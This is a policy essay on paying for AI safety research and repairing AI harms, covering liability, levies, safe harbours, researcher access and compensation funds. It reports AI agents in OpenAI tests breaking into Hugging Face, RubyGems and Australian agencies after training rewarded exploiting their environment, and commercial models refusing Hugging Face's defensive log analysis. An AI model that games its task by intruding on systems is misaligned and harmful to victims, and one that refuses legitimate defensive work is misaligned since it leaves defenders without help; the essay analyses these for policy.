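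Liability can also create customers for safety technology. Galasso and Luo found that when American states capped some of the damages doctors could owe patients, patents for medical devices fell by 15%. Doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits probably had less interest in devices that help prevent mistakes. By the same logic, making deployers liable for their own carelessness should encourage other companies to develop tools for monitoring AI agents.

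Medical implants provide the best evidence of the opposite effect. Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek a few thousand dollars' worth of material for the implants. DuPont eventually won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers, which were not involved in the lawsuits. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out the types of implant involved in the litigation. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The two groups had followed similar trends before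 then, and foreign companies, which had better access to other suppliers, were less affected. Both findings make it fairly convincing that the suppliers' withdrawal caused the fall.

In 1998, Congress exempted such suppliers from liability unless they helped to design or produce the implant. Patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

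This is good evidence for exempting cloud hosts and chip makers that sell the same product to everyone. It applies less well to frontier developers, which know more about their models than their customers do, can update those models and earn billions from selling access. But a developer might treat one small market as DuPont did. For example, it could refuse to serve hospitals' software suppliers if they brought in $1 million a year and exposed it to $40 million in legal costs.

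Lawsuits against the maker of a product seem to do less lasting damage. In their 2024 paper, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. During litigation, which lasted seven years on average, defendants became about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Their patenting did not slow, their rate of new product introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended, and devices introduced during or after it were safer. But an AI developer that held back new models for seven years would probably no longer be at the frontier.

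Publicity about a harm can prompt manufacturers to do safety research even when they pay no damages. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital revealed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had configured the scanner wrongly, and courts cleared the manufacturers. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* reports that patent applications related to radiation safety then more than doubled relative to those for other radiation diagnostic technologies. The largest manufacturers led the increase. They revived a technique they had long set aside, which could cut doses by up to 80% or 90%, because newspaper coverage had made hospitals want it.

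AI customers might similarly pay for safer models if they knew which ones were dangerous. That would protect other people less, because they don't choose the model that harms them.

### Requiring a share of research spending

If liability produces too little safety research, the law could require developers to spend a fixed share of their budgets on it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their budgets on safety and ethical use.

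The proposal has had little legal effect. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all set rules for developers, but none requires them to spend a set share of their budget on safety research. In 2023 OpenAI made a smaller, voluntary promise to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team assigned to this work in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much compute.

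OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on R&D in the first quarter of 2026, so a one-third requirement would have meant spending about $2.9 billion on safety research in three months. Over a year, that would come to $19 million for each of the roughly 600 people who did technical safety research worldwide in 2025. Experiments on large models could use up a lot of money, but having to spend this much at once would make developers even more tempted to relabel product work as safety research. A requirement could start at a few per cent and rise as more researchers enter the field, with an outside auditor deciding what counts.

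Even if the share of a developer's resources that goes to safety research is measured honestly, the developer still chooses what to study. It would probably choose research that improves its products over research that might show it should not release them.

### A levy on developers

Under a levy, developers pay and somebody else decides how to spend the money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $16.8 million, more than CAISI had for the whole of fiscal 2026. A 0.5% levy would raise $84 million, the Institute for Progress's estimate of the annual cost of an equipped CAISI. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at that level for four quarters, a 0.125% levy would raise the same amount over the year.

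A 0.5% levy would hardly affect prices. If the developer passed on all of it, a customer who pays $20 a month would pay another ten cents.

Revenue is an easy base for setting the payment of a company that sells little except AI, but not for Google, which uses AI to improve its search engine and sells advertisements next to the results. A statute would need a rule for how much of that income to count as AI revenue, and Google's accountants would know far more about the split than the tax office. A payment based on revenue would also miss a well-funded start-up that has not sold anything. A minimum payment, perhaps $1 million a year for any developer above the compute threshold in SB 53, would cover such companies.

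Income from a levy could be erratic. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic would have raised about $1.2 million in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 million in the first half of 2026. No research office can sensibly expand that fast, and a slump could force it to lay off staff just as struggling developers were cutting their own safety work. The fund should save some of its income in good years and commit to funding its researchers for several years at a time.

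A levy does not make developers more careful, because careful and careless ones pay the same rate. It should therefore supplement liability, and paying it should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

American drug companies have paid the FDA fees since 1992, and these now fund about two-thirds of its spending on human medicines. The money has made reviews faster. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over what the agency will deliver in return, so the companies have some influence over their regulator's priorities. An AI levy would be safer if it had no expiry date and developers had no say in how the money was spent.

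### Taxes and donations

General taxation is the obvious way to pay for findings that help everyone, but American politicians have praised CAISI while giving it little money. Congress gave the office $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to make CAISI permanent, proposed $100 million a year in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew exactly what the office would need.

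Funding is short despite support for increasing it. Twenty-six organisations, including the business-software company Workday and a software industry association, asked Congress in April 2026 to increase funding for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). No frontier AI company signed their letter. A levy would make the office less dependent on the yearly budget, but a legislature that won't appropriate $100 million may not vote for a levy either.

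Donors can act faster than governments and can pay for work that politicians or companies dislike. But there are few of them, so if one large foundation changes its priorities, dozens of research groups may have to look for money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation could replace the lost funding, and could reduce its conflict of interest by giving the money irrevocably to an independent fund that chooses the projects.

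### Safe harbours

A safe harbour encourages safety work by giving developers immunity from some legal claims if they agree to outside audits and disclosure. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls it the "carrot" and ordinary liability the "stick". In principle, a company can be more open about what it finds if it no longer fears that its own documents will be used against it in court.

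Giving developers immunity in return for safety work can leave victims with large losses. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm a year, and a $2 million audit would prevent $3 million of it. Under strict liability, the developer would buy the audit anyway. If the law offered full immunity in return for the audit, victims would bear the remaining $7 million, and the developer would have no financial reason to look for ways to reduce it. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported comes close to this arrangement for catastrophes, because developers earn its protection partly by publishing safety reports.

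A narrower safe harbour would remove only punitive damages, so victims would still recover their losses. A developer would qualify if it had tested for the danger, published the results and reported the incident promptly. This would address Ramakrishnan's concern that a record of what the company knew can lead to punitive damages.

Outside researchers need a safe harbour too. Many developers' terms of use forbid customers from trying to break a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to do. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Such a promise costs developers very little, and a legislature could make it binding.

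### Who should do the research

The body that pays for research doesn't have to carry it out. A levy could pay for a university laboratory, and a government grant could pay for work inside a company. The table compares the main candidates.

| | Company teams | Public institutes | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full, for their own models | Mostly by agreement, with some access to classified information | By agreement, except for open-weight models |
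| Independence | Managers can shelve findings | No company pays them, but politicians can silence them | Can publish, but need developers' permission for access and donors' money |
| Pay | Highest, partly in the company's shares | Limited by government pay rules | Varies, usually well below company pay |
| Continuity | Depends on the company's strategy | Depends on yearly budgets and elections | Depends on grants, often for a few years |

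Company teams have to do much of the safety research because some of it involves changing how a frontier model is trained. They also have the compute to repeat an experiment at full scale. But a researcher who owns shares in the company may lose money if a finding delays a release, and so may the manager who decides whether to publish the finding.

Public institutes are best suited to testing models against a common standard and checking developers' claims. Their main difficulty is recruitment. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested "tours of duty" in government. Short stays bring in up-to-date knowledge, but a tester may be about to join, or rejoin, the company whose model they are testing. A waiting period before such moves would be sensible.

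Nonprofits can investigate questions that neither companies nor governments want to raise, but they have their own ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading testing groups and make up much of their staff, and he thinks many probably still own shares in their former employers. The groups also need access from developers, which gives them a strong reason not to offend them. He sees similar pressures on academics. Banning former employees would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, so it would be more practical to require testers to disclose their shares and stay out of work on companies they have a stake in.

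Research can remain independent even when industry pays for part of it. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers set up the Health Effects Institute to study air pollution, and agreed to share its core costs equally. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed two studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths, which industry critics had disputed. The arrangement prevented the car makers from steering the work by choosing the researchers, and protected the agency from accusations of buying the answer it wanted. An AI research fund could copy this design by drawing money from both a levy and taxes, and by giving neither developers nor officials a majority on its board.

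### Guaranteeing access and compute

An independent fund would still depend on developers if they could deny its researchers access to their models. A law could give accredited researchers a right to study a frontier model on the developer's own machines, with the model's safeguards removed where the work requires it. The developer could object to a particular person on security grounds, but an outside official should decide whether the objection is justified. Otherwise, developers might use security as a pretext to exclude the groups that had published the most damaging findings.

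The same law could require developers to set aside compute for outside researchers. If OpenAI had reserved 0.1% of its compute at the end of 2025, researchers could have used about 1,700 H100-equivalents, nearly five times as many as the Institute for Progress's compute allowance for an equipped CAISI would rent. The developer should not be able to read the researchers' test questions, because it could then train its next model to pass the tests. To prevent this, developers could pay for compute that the fund rents from another company, at least for experiments that don't need the developer's secret weights.

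Researchers also need a right to publish. Developers can reasonably ask for time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it, and security researchers often allow about 90 days. An access agreement that lets the developer veto publication is much worse, because outsiders will see only the favourable findings and can't tell how many others were withheld.

### When the government stops publication

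Governments can also suppress findings. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in a cyberattack. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI.

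On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supports the NSA's work but asks the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He points out that CAISI had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, by publishing its tests of them. CAISI had published the most recent of these tests on 1 May, less than six weeks before the newspaper report.

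A report that explains exactly how a model broke into a power company's network would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep some results secret, but not all of them. CAISI could publish which dangers it tested for, how serious the problems were and whether the developer had fixed them, and send the technical details only to people who need them. Without that information, hospitals and banks can't choose the safer model, insurers can't price the risk, and AI developers won't face the kind of pressure that led scanner makers to reduce radiation.

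More money would not solve this problem, because even with $84 million a year CAISI would still have to obey an order not to publish. Congress could require it to release a summary of every test within, say, 90 days, and let officials withhold specific details only if they give a congressional committee written reasons. Congress could also give CAISI's head a fixed term, although American courts may let a president dismiss the head anyway. Relying on a single public tester would therefore be unwise. If a levy also paid for a university laboratory and a nonprofit, each with its own right of access, a government that wanted to hide a finding would have to stop all three from publishing it.

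## Repairing harm after it happens

Precautions sometimes fail even when a developer has tested its model carefully. Somebody then has to stop the harm, fix its cause, restore what it damaged and compensate the people it hurt. This work, known as remediation, involves seven tasks.

| Task | Who can do it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the harm | Victim, developer or cloud host | The victim sees the damage and the developer has the agent's logs |
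| Contain it | Victim, on its own systems; developer or host, by stopping the agent | The victim may not know whom to call |
| Diagnose the cause | Developer and victim, with outside specialists | Each has only part of the evidence |
| Correct the model | Developer, if the model is closed; whoever runs a copy, if its weights are public | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Notify the people affected | Developer, once it knows; victim, for its own users | The developer may not know whom its agents harmed |
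| Restore damaged systems | Their owner | Small owners lack staff and money |
| Compensate the victims | Developer, deployer, insurer or public fund | The parties dispute fault and the amount |

Money helps with all of these, but for most of them, control of the damaged system, the model or the logs matters more. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how different parties can divide the work.

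### Detecting, containing and diagnosing

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the first warning came from the company's own monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and keys, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which left some of the repair work to people who had no part in the incident. At that point, the company did not know whose agents had broken in.

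OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice the problem. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the tests could continue. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI discovered over the weekend of 18 July that its own tests were responsible, and called Hugging Face on 20 July. The intrusion had ended a week before that call.

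Safeguards on commercial AI models made diagnosis harder than necessary for the victim, Hugging Face. It had a record of more than 17,000 actions to analyse, and it first tried commercial frontier models. They refused much of the work because the record was full of attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

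A local hospital would probably have had neither the chips nor the staff to do this. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its cyber tools, but only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. Developers could vet emergency responders in advance, including government cyber agencies and nonprofits, so that responders could use a capable model to help a victim on the first day.

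Only OpenAI could investigate its own side. Its staff said in August that they had used 3 million hours of computing on AI chips and searched more than 7 billion logs. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites three infrastructure experts who valued that computing at between $4 million and $15 million. Forlini's best guess was about $7 million, nearly half of CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026. Even a public investigator with the legal right to see every log might therefore have been unable to afford to search them. This is a good argument for making the developer pay for the computing while someone else directs the search.

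### Correcting or withdrawing the model

OpenAI deactivated the internal research model that was mainly responsible, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It did this quickly because the model had no customers, but correcting the cause will take longer. According to Constantin, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment instead of solving the assigned task. Victims can rebuild their servers, but that won't change how OpenAI trains its next model.

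Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new controls that add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes, but told reporters they were not a direct reaction to the intrusion. Some corrections may be much cheaper. OpenAI ran an automatic review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, the news site CyberScoop reports.

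If the model had been open-weight, its developer could have published a safer version but could not have recalled the old one. The only remedy left would have been for everyone else to strengthen their defences at their own expense.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, has the same limit. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it. That could work for a closed model on a company's own servers. The bill would also make developers report certain incidents, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. The Hugging Face intrusion came out of a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

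### Telling the victims

OpenAI's week-long delay in telling Hugging Face was short compared with the delays in its other incidents. In May, somebody flooded the software library RubyGems with hundreds of malicious packages, and its maintainers had to stop accepting new accounts while they dealt with the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, three researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents in September and reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems before then. Willison suggests that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face intrusion, or it found the attack and kept quiet.

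OpenAI's apology to Australia also came late. Its models accessed the systems of four government agencies in June. At the end of September, the company named the agencies, apologised and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

Early notice saves victims money because a company that doesn't know who attacked it has to assume the worst. If each day of uncertainty costs a victim $200,000 in staff and specialists, hearing a week earlier saves it $1.4 million. A developer that could warn the victim a week earlier by spending $1 million on better monitoring should do so, but it gains financially only if it would otherwise have to pay the victim's repair costs.

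Eastland reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, in its October demand for disclosure and repair, also said it would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action". The statement has very little legal force of its own, because a White House task force cannot create a duty for private companies by announcing one. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to issue a rule under an existing law. Until then, no victim can sue a developer, and no court can fine one, for ignoring the statement. The administration could still investigate developers under existing laws or stop buying their products, so they have some reason to comply.

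Binding laws leave gaps in what developers must tell victims. State data-breach laws generally require the company that held the stolen data to warn the people affected, so in this case the duty would fall on Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report the most serious safety incidents within 15 days, but to a state emergency office, not to the victim.

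A useful statute would specify whom a developer must tell and what it must tell them, including which files its agents copied and whether it has deleted the copies. It would also set a deadline, perhaps 72 hours. If that period began only when the developer discovered the incident, a company that rarely checked its logs could wait for months without breaking the law. The statute should therefore require developers to search their logs at set intervals, and promptly after any similar incident.

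### Who paid for the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI paid for its own investigation and new controls, and its research was delayed. Forlini cautions that the computing may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget, in which case the company gave up some experiments but spent no extra money. Hugging Face first covered its own costs, including staff who worked around the clock, outside specialists and rebuilt machines. Its disclosure does not include the amount.

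Clement Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute and the agents' full records, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its findings in a technical report on 26 August. The report is useful, but it is the company's own account rather than the raw records Delangue had requested.

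OpenAI has separately promised $1 billion in credits, access and training to help water utilities, community banks, open-source maintainers and others defend themselves (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*). Organisations can benefit whether or not OpenAI's agents harmed them, so the programme is closer to prevention than compensation.

When a developer pays in computing power or credits, the court order or settlement should also state whether the amount is the list price or the developer's cost. Forlini cites a December 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI sold computing at a 70% margin. At that margin, credits with a list price of $100 million would cost the company about $30 million to supply.

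Delangue said he believed there was "no malicious intent". When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The US hacking statute lets victims sue for the cost of investigating and restoring their systems, but they have to prove that the access was intentional, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

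The public interest group that sued OpenAI in September is not seeking damages. It says it has a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". State attorneys general have demanded records, but a penalty paid to a state would not reimburse Hugging Face.

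Hugging Face could afford to wait to find out whose agent was responsible. Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for about $13 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A volunteer-run software library or a small clinic might have closed during the wait.

### When nothing can be restored

No developer can undo a death the way Hugging Face could rebuild its servers. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They asked for damages and for court orders requiring age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

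OpenAI provided part of that remedy without a court judgment. It introduced parental controls about five weeks after the parents sued, and in February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from ChatGPT. The company cited low use, and some users who had grown attached to the model objected. The lawsuit and its publicity may have influenced both decisions, but a company can reverse a voluntary change at any time.

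OpenAI contests the claim for damages. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the case goes to trial, the jury will have to judge whether OpenAI was at fault and how much ChatGPT contributed to Adam's suicide.

A court order has an advantage over damages in cases like this because it can protect every later user. But it also requires a judge to make decisions about product design. Making a chatbot end a conversation automatically might stop it from giving dangerous advice, but it might also cut off someone in crisis from the only thing they were willing to talk to. A court may do better to set a result, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test, and let the developer decide how to achieve it. An outside monitor with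 access to the model would then have to run the test after each update.

### Three funds that pay when nobody else does

Lawsuits and court orders need a defendant. Three American programmes can pay for harm when the responsible party is unknown, bankrupt or unwilling, or when the cause is too hard to prove. Unlike an industry pool, which covers a known member's debt, these programmes have staff who deal directly with sites or claimants.

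| Fund | Who finances it | Who decides | Sums involved | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund | Taxes on oil and chemicals, general taxation, polluters | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | About $1.1 billion of federal money a year by 2013 | Slow clean-ups, heavy legal costs |
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Mostly a tax on oil, plus spillers' repayments | A Coast Guard office | Up to $1 billion per spill in 2010 | Too small for the worst spills, lapses in the tax |
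| Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | A tax on each vaccine dose | Judicial officers of a federal court | More than $5 billion on roughly 12,000 claims by 2025 | Long waits, payment limits dating from 1986 |

Congress created Superfund in 1980 to clean up toxic sites. The EPA can order a polluter to do the work, or do the work itself and bill the polluter. A polluter that refuses an order without good reason may owe up to three times the cleanup cost, in addition to the cost itself. A similar power would be useful against an AI developer that delayed repairs, because an agency could hire specialists to restore a victim's systems and seek the cost from the developer later.

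Superfund has been much less successful at keeping its costs down and its funding steady. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton and Dixon, 1992) found that insurers spent 88% of their Superfund money on lawyers and other transaction costs, while very large industrial companies spent 21%. The taxes that financed the fund expired in 1995, and by the end of 2003 it had almost run out. Congress did not restore the taxes until 2021 and 2022. The EPA finished building the clean-up works at 85 sites in 1999 but at only 14 in 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The fund also pays nothing to people made ill by the pollution. An AI fund would need a tax with no expiry date and a rule that it compensate people who were harmed as well as pay to fix systems.

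The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a better model for intrusions by AI agents. A fishing business that loses income to a spill must normally ask the spiller to pay first. If the spiller refuses, or 90 days pass without a settlement, the business can claim from the fund, which then tries to recover the money from the spiller. The Coast Guard can also draw on the fund immediately to contain a spill, even if nobody knows which ship it came from. RubyGems needed similar emergency funding in May, four months before anyone publicly connected the attack to OpenAI.

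The fund was far too small for the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the worst spill in American history. It could pay at most $1 billion, while the spill eventually cost BP about $65 billion. Victims received more than the fund's limit only because BP was rich enough to pay. The tax that finances the fund, recently nine cents a barrel, has also lapsed several times.

Under the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, claimants don't have to show that anyone was careless. A table lists injuries and the time within which they must appear. If somebody has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. People with other injuries must prove causation. Manufacturers pay 75 cents per dose for each disease it protects against. The programme usually pays claimants' lawyers even when a reasonable claim fails, which removes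 one of the main obstacles to bringing a small case.

The US programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries is still slow. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims since 1999 had taken several years, and the law allows only eight special masters, the judicial officers who hear them. The limit of $250,000 for pain and suffering has not changed since 1986, so inflation has removed about two-thirds of its value. Most claims over Covid vaccines go to a separate programme with a stricter standard of proof. By 2025 that programme had received more than 13,000 claims over Covid vaccines and treatments and paid only a few dozen, so setting up a fund does not guarantee that victims will get anything.

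An AI version of the table would work for some injuries. It could include a presumption that an agent caused the damage if logs showed that it had entered a system without permission and files disappeared within the next hour. The table would not work for suicide, which has many causes and was common before chatbots existed. There is no evidence comparable to the vaccine studies to support a presumption either way, so families like the Raines would still need to go to court.

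Any AI fund would also have to check that an AI system was involved, since victims of ordinary hackers would have a reason to blame one. It would need investigators and a legal right to see developers' logs. The payments themselves might be affordable. Paying $100,000 each to 1,000 small organisations a year would cost $100 million, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue alone, annualised from the third quarter of 2026.

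### Speed for victims, pressure on developers

A fund can pay within months, and that speed may matter more to a small victim than the amount. A clinic with $100,000 in the bank and a $300,000 repair bill cannot wait four years for a judgment, so it may accept $50,000 from the developer in the first week. If the clinic could expect payment from a fund, it could refuse that offer.

A compensation fund weakens deterrence, at least if it replaces lawsuits. Vaccine makers pay the same tax on a dose however much care they take, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that people injured by a vaccine can't sue over its design. Congress could accept this partly because the Food and Drug Administration has to approve each vaccine before anyone sells it. AI models don't need any equivalent approval, so copying the vaccine programme would remove pressure on developers without replacing it.

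The oil fund avoids much of this problem because it pays the victim and then seeks the money from the spiller. In the earlier example, a $4 million precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. If a fund financed by a flat tax replaced lawsuits, the precaution would save the developer nothing. But if the fund paid the victims and then recovered 90% of the money from the developer, the developer would take the precaution, because it would save $4.5 million, more than the precaution costs.

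A recovery rate of 90% is ambitious, but a fund has advantages over individual victims. It can combine hundreds of small losses into one case, employ its own technical experts and wait years for a judgment. If the developer is bankrupt or nobody can identify it, the fund recovers nothing and the tax covers the loss, so the victims are no worse off.

Victims also have less reason to help once they have been paid. The fund should therefore require them to preserve their logs and transfer the part of their claim that it has covered, while leaving them free to sue for the rest. It could exclude the first few thousand dollars of each loss so that organisations still have a reason to protect themselves. Even that might be too much for a library run by volunteers, and paying for its defences in advance would be cheaper than repeatedly repairing it.
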